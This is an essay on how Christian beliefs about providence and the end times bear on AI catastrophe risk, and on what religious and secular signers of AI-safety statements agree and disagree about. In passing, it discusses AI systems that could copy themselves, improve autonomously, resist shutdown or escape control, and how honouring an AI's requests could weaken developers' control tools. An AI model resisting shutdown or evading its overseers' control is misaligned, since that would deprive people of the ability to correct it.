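| 1 Thessalonians 4:17: believers "who are alive, who are left" will meet Christ | Wygnański's critic | Some people are alive |
| Nicene Creed: Christ will judge the living and the dead | Wygnański's critic | Some people are alive, on the usual reading |

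Reedy relies on one of the weakest texts. He also leaves out the end of the verse, where the author mentions the "destruction of the ungodly", which would have helped his case a little. Five verses later, the same author tells believers to live in a way that hastens the day of God. This suggests that people's conduct can affect when the end comes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their choices don't matter. Dan Wells also overlooks a better text. He cites a chapter of 1 Corinthians but misses a later verse in it, where Paul writes that "we shall not all sleep", meaning that some believers will never die.

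Dan Wells also concludes too quickly that, because God controls the end of the world, AI will not cause it. In the Old Testament, God punishes Judah through Babylon's armies, so a disaster can have human causes and still belong to God's plan. Another commenter on the encyclical guessed that Leo discusses nuclear war but not an AI takeover because only war fits the story of the Second Coming. But human extinction would contradict the creed equally whether war or AI caused it.

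The passages about the living are harder to reconcile with human extinction. Augustine allowed that "the living and the dead" could mean the righteous and the unrighteous, but that reading doesn't explain Paul's words to the Thessalonians. In *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, Wygnański argues that the Church formed its doctrines when nobody could imagine humanity destroying itself, so theologians must now develop them. He compares humanity to a believer who falls away. His critic answered that the comparison fails because, according to scripture, some individuals will be lost, but Christ will find people living when he comes. The critic's argument is stronger, because Christians who think God inspired Paul will assume that God foresaw nuclear weapons, even if Paul may not have.

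So a Christian can reasonably conclude that humanity will not die out first, but the number of people who will be left is much harder to determine. Every text in the table would still hold true if only ten thousand of 8.2 billion people survived. According to the Bible, God has already preserved humanity through one worldwide disaster with only the eight people on Noah's ark. According to the Holy See's summary of the Catechism, Christ's kingdom will not triumph "without one last assault by the powers of evil". A Catholic who uses this teaching to rule out extinction must also accept its prediction of terrible suffering.

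Senior Catholics speak as though self-destruction were possible. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by the Vatican's doctrine and culture offices, quotes John Paul II's warning that people can turn the world into a garden or "a pile of rubble". It calls for a stand against technologies that inherently threaten life, to keep humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction". At a 2025 meeting in the Vatican, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, contrasted humanity's survival with its extinction and blamed people for the threat, according to Catholic Outlook's *Vatican Meeting on “The End of the World”*. None of these statements settles whether extinction could come before Christ's return, and "self-destruction" may mean something short of extinction. But these Catholics evidently didn't think the doctrine made such warnings pointless.

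### How Christians for Impact replies

The Christian careers charity takes up the objection that God would not allow an AI catastrophe and gives four replies.

#### God has allowed vast disasters

Christians for Impact points to the world wars, the Spanish flu and the bubonic plague, which killed tens of millions of people. Anyone who thinks that God would never permit an AI catastrophe has to explain why he permitted those. An AI catastrophe might be far worse, but no text in the table sets a maximum number of deaths that God would allow. The comparison with past disasters doesn't address extinction, because humanity survived all of them.

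#### The dangers do not depend on extinction

The charity says that the events experts describe as extinction risks could also be extremely bad without killing everyone. An engineered virus, for example, might kill most of the world's population but never reach a few remote islands. The charity makes this argument instead of trying to persuade Christians that extinction is possible.

This is the most useful of the four replies, because a believer can accept it without changing any doctrine. But it requires Christians to give up the argument that AI matters more than everything else because it could end human history, which was Ozy Brennan's complaint.

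#### Christ's return could interrupt an extinction

On the traditional view, people could start something that would otherwise kill everyone, but Christ would return before it did. Christians for Impact adds that this would still be doomsday.

The reply is consistent with the creed, but Christians pray for Christ's return, so a disaster that brought it about might seem welcome. Paul rejects such reasoning in Romans, where he condemns doing evil so that good may come. Another problem is that, according to the Holy See's Catechism, only God the Father determines the moment of the Last Judgment, so engineers could not force him to act by building a dangerous machine. A Catholic can answer that God has always known what the engineers would do and chose his moment accordingly.

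Wygnański rejects any presumption of a last-minute rescue. He says that avoiding responsibility by labelling a man-made disaster the final catastrophe of scripture is a "counsel to despair". His warning applies even if Christ would intervene before humanity died out. Nobody knows how many people would die first, so someone who relied on the rescue could still be responsible for billions of deaths.

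#### God may act through people

In the Bible, God saves the Israelites from their enemies several times through human leaders. Christians for Impact infers that he may prevent an AI catastrophe through human effort too. Leo similarly writes in the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that God will bless "every authentic human effort to cooperate with him for the good", though a blessing does not guarantee that the effort will succeed.

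One participant in the debate with Wygnański argued that people could be sure of avoiding extinction because they were going to work at it, just as he was sure he would finish writing his comment because he intended to. Wygnański's critic objected that this leaves God with nothing to do, whereas Christians believe he actively intervenes in the world.

A story in Acts combines the two views. Paul is a prisoner on a ship in a storm, and an angel promises that everyone aboard will live. When the sailors try to escape in the lifeboat, Paul tells the soldiers that they cannot survive unless the sailors stay. Their survival depends on both God's promise and the sailors' work. The story doesn't resolve Brennan's objection that work cannot change an outcome God has already guaranteed. The promise also covered only the lives of the people aboard, and the ship broke up on a sandbar. Likewise, Christians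 who believe that God has guaranteed humanity's survival have no such guarantee for their cities, governments or most of their neighbours.

### John Wyatt's middle view

John Wyatt told Evangelicals Now that talk of extinction is overblown, but that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. He was judging how likely extinction is and gave the newspaper no theological reason for his view, so a convincing account of how an AI system could kill everyone might change his mind. Reedy doesn't expect extinction either, but such an account should not change his mind, because he thinks God has settled the matter.

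Wyatt does not predict deaths, but hospitals, water companies and food distributors depend on computer systems, so a long enough failure would kill people, though no one knows how many. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister interviewed for the same article, took hope from the story of the Tower of Babel because it "reminds us of God's continuing plans for humanity". Humanity continues in that story, but the builders lose their city and their common language.

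### What the doctrine does to the numbers

Take a believer who puts the chance of extinction at zero but gives a 5% chance to an AI disaster that kills a third of the world's 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths is

0.05 × (8.2 billion ÷ 3) ≈ 137 million.

The 5% is only an illustration. An expected toll of 137 million is higher than the combined death toll of both world wars. Lowering the chance from 5% to 4% would save about 27 million lives in expectation, nearly all of them those of people already alive. The believer can think this reduction is worth a great deal of money and effort now without having an opinion about the distant future, provided that some available measure would lower the risk.

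A secular neighbour might agree about the 5% but also see a separate 1% chance of extinction. To estimate the number of future lives, the neighbour could use Stefan Riedener's figure of 10^17, which assumes humanity could last another billion years.

| Expected loss of life | Believer | Secular neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster that kills a third | 137 million | 137 million |
| Extinction, counting people now alive | 0 | 82 million |
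| Total among people now alive | 137 million | 219 million |
| Future people who would never live | 0 | 10^15 |

Among people now alive, the neighbour's total is only 1.6 times the believer's, and both totals are so large that the believer and the neighbour should support many of the same precautions. In the last row, however, the neighbour's figure is about seven million times the believer's whole total. If the future lasted a thousand years instead of a billion, the neighbour's overall total would be about nine times the believer's. The table leaves out a further difference for anyone who agrees with Riedener that extinction would be a wrong of its own kind, regardless of how many lives were lost.

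The believer may also take too much comfort from giving extinction a probability of zero. The believer could accept the neighbour's account of what AI could do and deny only that it could kill everyone. If God prevented the disaster altogether in the 1% of cases where the neighbour expects extinction, the 82 million expected deaths would disappear. If he preserved only a remnant, nearly all of those deaths would remain, and the two people would expect almost the same number of deaths among people now alive. Neither the creed nor Paul's letters give any reason to expect prevention rather than a remnant.

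Forecasts also suggest that the doctrine does not cover much of the danger. Wygnański cites a study that put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from human-made dangers of all kinds, at 20%, and the chance of extinction at 6%. If the 20% includes extinction, a believer who rules out extinction still faces a 14% chance of a disaster that some people survive.

### Whether trust in God lowers effort

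Believers might still do less, even if the doctrine gives them no good reason to. Torres (2017) raised this worry in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A 2009 survey by the researcher Bruce Tonn had found that Christians overwhelmingly do not believe humans will become extinct, and people may neglect a danger they think impossible. The worry applies to many people, since the Pew Research Center expects 87% of the world's population to have a religion by 2050.

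Some who trust God to preserve humanity still want precautions. J. D. Bauman of Christians for Impact wrote in a comment on Reedy's article that he trusts God with the future of the earth while doing what he can to help prevent its destruction. Dan Wells wants guardrails built into AI because its makers and users are sinners. Wygnański points out that Jesus first sent his disciples out with no bag or money, to teach them trust, and later told them to take both. But these people chose to write about the subject, so they are a poor guide to what most believers do.

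The best evidence comes from a psychological study, *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues, 2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, the psychologists surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, two kinds of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They asked how soon the world would end, whether humans or God would cause it, how much control the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each person then read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

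Nearly a third of respondents believed that the world would end in their lifetime. They tended to see the risks as more severe and to support extreme action against them. But those who believed that God or another supernatural force would cause the end were less willing to support such action. The pattern held after the psychologists controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and several other traits.

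That is some evidence for Torres's worry, though the study is observational, so it can't show that the belief causes the reluctance. The measures were also drastic: Petrova's examples are imposing martial law and spending a massive share of the national budget on one problem. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes the result more loosely as lower support for "preventive measures", but someone could oppose martial law and still want safety tests for AI.

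Respondents also meant different things by the end of the world. Matthew Billet, the lead author, said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet. This section concerns only the belief that God will keep people alive until the world ends, which is different from the belief that God will end it.

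The psychologists were surprised to find that people who thought the end would be good were more tolerant of the risks but also more supportive of extreme action against them. Billet told DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and think they have a part in bringing it about, can tolerate threats that distress others. If he is right, telling a congregation that God has the future in hand may increase or reduce their effort, depending on whether the preacher also tells them they have work to do.

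The study offers little direct evidence about AI. With five categories of risk, only about 280 people would have read about the technological one, which combined AI with disinformation. The published summaries don't give separate results for AI, so they don't show whether people who trust in providence would be less willing to have inspectors in AI laboratories.

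## What religious and secular groups sign together, and where they part

People who trust God to preserve humanity and people who expect no rescue have signed the same demands about AI. A disagreement between them is real, rather than rhetorical, if settling it would change what someone should do, such as which measures to support.

The Oxford Oath, a draft pledge for people who work on AI, lets them begin with either "In the presence of God" or "In the light of truth and my conscience" (OCTAI, *Oxford Oath and open letter text*). Everyone then makes the same promises, including to build with restraint and to keep their work governable, so a Christian and an atheist can disagree about the opening and still commit to the same practices.

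The test works for only one measure at a time. Two people who both want inspectors in AI laboratories today may disagree in twenty years about whether to license a superintelligence, so a rhetorical dispute can later become a real one.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In its single sentence, the signers call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

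Paolo Benanti, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026). The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, no broader group had ever signed an open letter about AI safety.

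In May 2025 Moore told Trump that he opposed building smarter-than-human machines beyond anyone's control. At the time he asked only for an advisory council, but by October he wanted a prohibition.

The reasons for the ban appear outside the Statement itself, in a separate paragraph of context that lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security and "even potential human extinction". Someone can sign because of any one of these concerns. A Christian who thinks God has ruled out human extinction would have found the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement awkward to sign, because it was about the risk of extinction, but can sign the 2025 text without that difficulty.

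The drafters also don't say who would enforce the ban or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The definition of superintelligence varies slightly too. In the context paragraph, it significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the press release it only has to outperform them on most such tasks. Developers would reach the looser threshold sooner, so a regulator would have to choose one definition.

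Public consent is no easier to establish. In the poll that the institute published with the Statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark claimed, based on the 5% figure, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But some of the 95% may have been undecided or wanted a race with some regulation.

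### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Declaration is much longer. Its drafters wrote it in a series of workshops, and a coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify it. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), it has 33 principles and came out on 4 March.

The central demand of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is that "Humanity must remain in control." Its signers want people to be able to understand, override and promptly shut down powerful AI systems. They also want a ban on superintelligence under nearly the same conditions as the October Statement, but the Declaration requires scientists to agree only that it "can be done safely", not that it "will be". Benanti used the same weaker wording in his essay.

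Elsewhere the Declaration is stricter. Its signers would ban the design of any system that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, even if it is not superintelligent. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were already helping to build their successors, so a ban on autonomous self-improvement could affect companies long before a ban on superintelligence did.

By May 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The religious organisations include Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. Kim, Rabbi Geoff Mitelman and Michael Baggot, the priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, signed as individuals. The secular groups include ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign to stop the development of superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. The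 institute's researchers have warned for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

The Declaration's preamble lists dangers to social stability, national security, prosperity, liberty and democracy, and then to childhood, family, faith and community. The Declaration does not mention extinction or God, and it gives no probability of a disaster. It also doesn't rank its 33 principles, so a signer who cares most about an off-switch and one who cares most about addictive chatbots have not had to decide which should come first.

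### What a signature shows

A signature shows that someone publicly supported a demand, but not why, how likely they think a catastrophe is, or what they would give up to prevent one. The Declaration's signers commit to especially little, because they only "agree with the spirit" of its principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, added its own statement that work is essential to human dignity and must be central to any debate about AI.

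Signers of the Statement disagree about what they signed. The text uses the word "prohibition", but Russell told the organisers that it was only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Kim is an example of how little one can infer from a signature. Kim (2026) opens *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, an opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal, with the "transformational opportunities" AI offers and says that people "must shape AI before it shapes us". He recalls joining a multifaith coalition in Rome in October 2025 to sign a text on AI ethics, which means he signed three shared documents in about six months. They show that he wants moral limits on AI, but not whether he expects a takeover. They also don't commit the evangelicals his association represents, who did not sign.

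The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise wrote that newer members of the wider coalition "don't necessarily share" the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

Moore's signature is better evidence of sincere concern than that of a campaigner who already opposed the industry and risked nothing by signing. Moore admires Trump, whose AI advisers, Perrigo reported, tended to dismiss the idea that a smarter-than-human system might escape control. Moore could lose some influence at the White House by signing a call for prohibition, so he probably means it.

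### Whether an AI system could have rights

The Declaration demands that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and that nobody design them "such that they deserve personhood". The demand about design makes sense only if a machine could deserve personhood. Benanti thinks none could. He wants AI systems to remain "legal objects, never subjects" regardless of their complexity, so for him the ban on legal personhood is enough.

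Nate Soares, Bourgon's colleague and the president of their institute, disagrees with him. Soares holds that sentient machines would have a moral claim on people if anyone managed to make them, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. He is also deeply afraid of superintelligence, so fearing AI evidently doesn't determine someone's view of what people would owe it.

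There is also a factual dispute about whether AI systems have experiences. Leo XIV, quoting his encyclical, told the scientists in October that AI systems have no experience and no body, and feel neither joy nor pain. Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves the matter open, saying the company wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude matters morally nor to "dismiss it out of hand".

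Benanti and Soares would disagree about a law that let a guardian go to court on behalf of an AI model that showed signs of distress during training. Benanti would have to oppose it, however strong the evidence of suffering, because the guardian would be enforcing a right. Soares would have reason to support it if he thought the model was sentient, so by the test this disagreement is real. A law against cruelty might narrow it, since Benanti's argument excludes rights but not protection, and many countries protect animals without making them legal persons.

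Whether such protections are safe is a separate question that theology does not help answer. The newsletter summarises J Bostock's argument that developers who honoured an AI system's requests to keep its memory and values would give up the tools they need to control it. The opposite argument, made on Redwood Research's podcast, is that protecting AI systems may make them more likely to cooperate.

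Companies are already legal persons, so legal personhood does not have to depend on having a mind. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal form that would let courts identify which AI agent did the damage and hold it to account. Leo worries that victims would face an entity without a face. His practical objection would lose much of its force if the scheme reliably gave victims someone to sue and money to collect, but he would be right if companies used it to shed their own liability. Believers and atheists can investigate together which of these would happen.

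The two sides also don't divide neatly by religion. Yuval Noah Harari, a secular historian, has called for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI, while one of Benanti's readers used the image of God to argue against Benanti. The reader wrote that people made in the image of "the ultimate Creator" might be able to create moral agents of their own, and that ruling this out showed a lack of imagination.

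### Whether to build superintelligence once it is safe

The Statement's signers have not agreed on what should happen once scientists and the public are satisfied. In his comment for the launch, Bengio wrote about what researchers must learn "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he would be willing to see it built. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary".

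Moore may think superintelligence immoral only because it is dangerous, in which case a proof of safety would remove that objection. He would still think it unnecessary, as Harari does, and the actor Stephen Fry said that people have no need to reach for it. Kim's comment was closer to Bengio's. Kim objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters", so he might accept superintelligence developed within such parameters.

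Someone who never wants superintelligence can still sign honestly, because the ban also lasts until the public agrees to lift it. Even if every scientist were satisfied, Moore could keep trying to persuade Americans to say no.

Moore and Bengio would both vote to ban superintelligence this year, so their disagreement makes no practical difference to a legislator deciding on a ban, but it already matters to someone drafting a treaty or a research budget. Bengio would want the treaty to say how the ban ends, and the budget to fund the design of systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Someone permanently opposed to superintelligence would leave out any provision for ending the ban and spend the money on useful tools and on catching violators. Some research would serve both aims, such as work on methods for controlling AI agents, which are valuable even if nobody ever builds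 a superintelligence.

### Whether altered humans would count as survivors

The Declaration complains in its preamble that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. The official text links to *The Merge*, a post in which Sam Altman argued that joining people with machines was probably the best outcome available. Michael Toscano, a Catholic who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, put the complaint more strongly when he endorsed the Declaration. He told Hardin that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

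In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo argues at some length against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. According to Commbox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, he regards those limits as part of being human, not defects to remove. He still thinks people should change, and one section of the Vatican's text describes an "authentic" way to become more than human, through God's grace.

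Altman and Leo could therefore look at the same future and disagree about whether humanity had survived it. An invented example shows when this would matter. Suppose a government has two plans. Under a long slowdown, people have a 90% chance of surviving much as they are. Under a crash programme to link human brains to AI, they have a 95% chance of leaving descendants, but descendants so altered that Leo might not recognise their way of life as human. If *v* is the value of the altered future compared with the ordinary one, the crash programme is better only when

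0.95 × *v* > 0.90, or *v* > 0.947.

Someone who counts altered descendants as full survivors sets *v* at 1 and chooses the brain links. Anyone who thinks more than about a twentieth of what matters would be lost chooses the slowdown. Altman and Leo would disagree about public money for linking healthy people to AI so that they can keep up with it. They need not disagree about an implant that lets a paralysed patient speak, because it heals an injury.

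Governments do not face this choice yet, and many atheists would side with Leo. But the dispute already affects estimates of existential risk. A forecaster who counts a merged humanity as a success will report a lower risk than one who counts it as a loss, even if they agree about what will happen.

### Possible disaster and present harm

Many religious leaders who speak about AI worry mostly about children and work. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), an article in TIME, describes a Texas pastor who feared that teenagers would confide in AI companions and become increasingly isolated. Baggot has counselled Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. He also objects to paying displaced workers to get out of the way, because the Church values labour for the inner growth and community ties it brings as well as for what it produces.

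Toscano has acted on such concerns by helping to run a network of religious leaders, academics and technologists. The network's policy group shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. When Russell signed the Statement, he stressed instead that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction.

Religious and secular groups can usually support the same laws. Making companies liable for damage, for example, would encourage them to test before release whether their chatbots could harm teenagers and whether their agents could break into a hospital's computers. In November 2025, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to override state AI laws, which cover both kinds of harm.

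A political bargain could divide campaigners. Suppose senators offered to pass strict rules for companion chatbots if campaigners dropped their demand for limits on more capable models. A campaigner who put present harm first would have a strong reason to accept, because the rules would protect children at once. Someone who shared Russell's fears would refuse, because a loss of control would harm those children too. Toscano has not said what he would do, and he might well refuse. The right choice would depend partly on evidence about how likely and how near a takeover is.

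Some secular critics dislike talk of future disasters even more than the clergy do, and the Future of Life Institute has also taken up present harms. Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, has a budget of up to $8 million and targets Americans who already feel AI's effects.

### Whether campaigners recruit clergy for their influence

This helps explain the suspicion that secular campaigners in the alliance want the clergy's audiences more than their opinions. Some evidence supports it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a secular group that works on AI safety, told Chow that some members of Congress are guided by their faith, so religious leaders "have a real impact in speaking to those people". The Institute for Security and Technology wants to give clergy discussion guides and short videos on AI safety. Its *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and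 Responsible AI Initiative* describes clergy as "among the most trusted voices" in many communities.

The Future of Life Institute has done more of this than anyone. Moore launched his letter to Trump at an event where the institute's William Jones moderated a panel with Moore and Tegmark. The institute has also supported a new Latter-day Saint group on AI and a meeting of 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi, where Jones led discussions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. Transformer later published Benanti's essay, but the funding doesn't show that the institute had any say in it.

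The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* says that about 84% of the world's people belong to a traditional religion, but their views are largely absent from discussions of AI strategy. The institute says it wants to help them voice concerns specific to their faiths. Many religious groups have also spoken up without its help. The Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution on AI in 2023, and Toscano's network has its own priorities.

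The Declaration is ambiguous evidence that the coalition's religious members are independent of the institute. Its principles on family bonds, faith communities and religious practice are not needed to prevent a takeover. Religious members may have insisted on them, or the organisers may have included them to attract religious members. It would be better evidence of independence if clergy publicly opposed the institute on something it cared about and remained welcome at its events.

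AI companies also court the clergy. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, a meeting with religious leaders in New York. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), Brian Boyd, who works with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach but also some earnest questioning. The same could be true of the institute's own outreach. A pastor recruited by a company or a campaign group may still be right, and can check the arguments independently.

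### Whose values alignment researchers consult

Religious people can also complain that researchers who talk about aligning AI with human values pay little attention to what most humans value. Toscano told Chow that if developers ignore what religious traditions have learned, the AI they build is bound to be bad for people.

Anthropic can reply that it has consulted religious leaders. They helped with Claude's constitution, and in 2026 the company held a series of meetings with them about how AI models could draw on many wisdom traditions, according to Deseret News' *How should Christians think about AI* (2026). But outsiders cannot easily tell how far companies act on the advice they hear, and religious leaders may give conflicting advice. Diana Gerson, a New York rabbi who attended the roundtable, said that religious communities "see priorities differently".

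Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, considers the meetings a distraction at best. She suspects that companies turned to religion after failing to find universal principles of ethics. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that such conversations assume companies will build these systems, when people should first ask whether they want them at all. Benanti and Moore ask the same question, at least about superintelligence.

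Alignment researchers' more basic reply is that losing control of an AI system would hurt a monastery as much as a technology company, so a Muslim and an atheist who disagree about how people should live can both support research to prevent it. The complaint matters in practice once the research succeeds and someone has to choose the AI's goals. A hospital might then have to decide whether its AI adviser should give every dying patient the same counsel or follow the teaching of each patient's religion. Making the AI more reliable would not settle this, because it could follow either instruction equally well.
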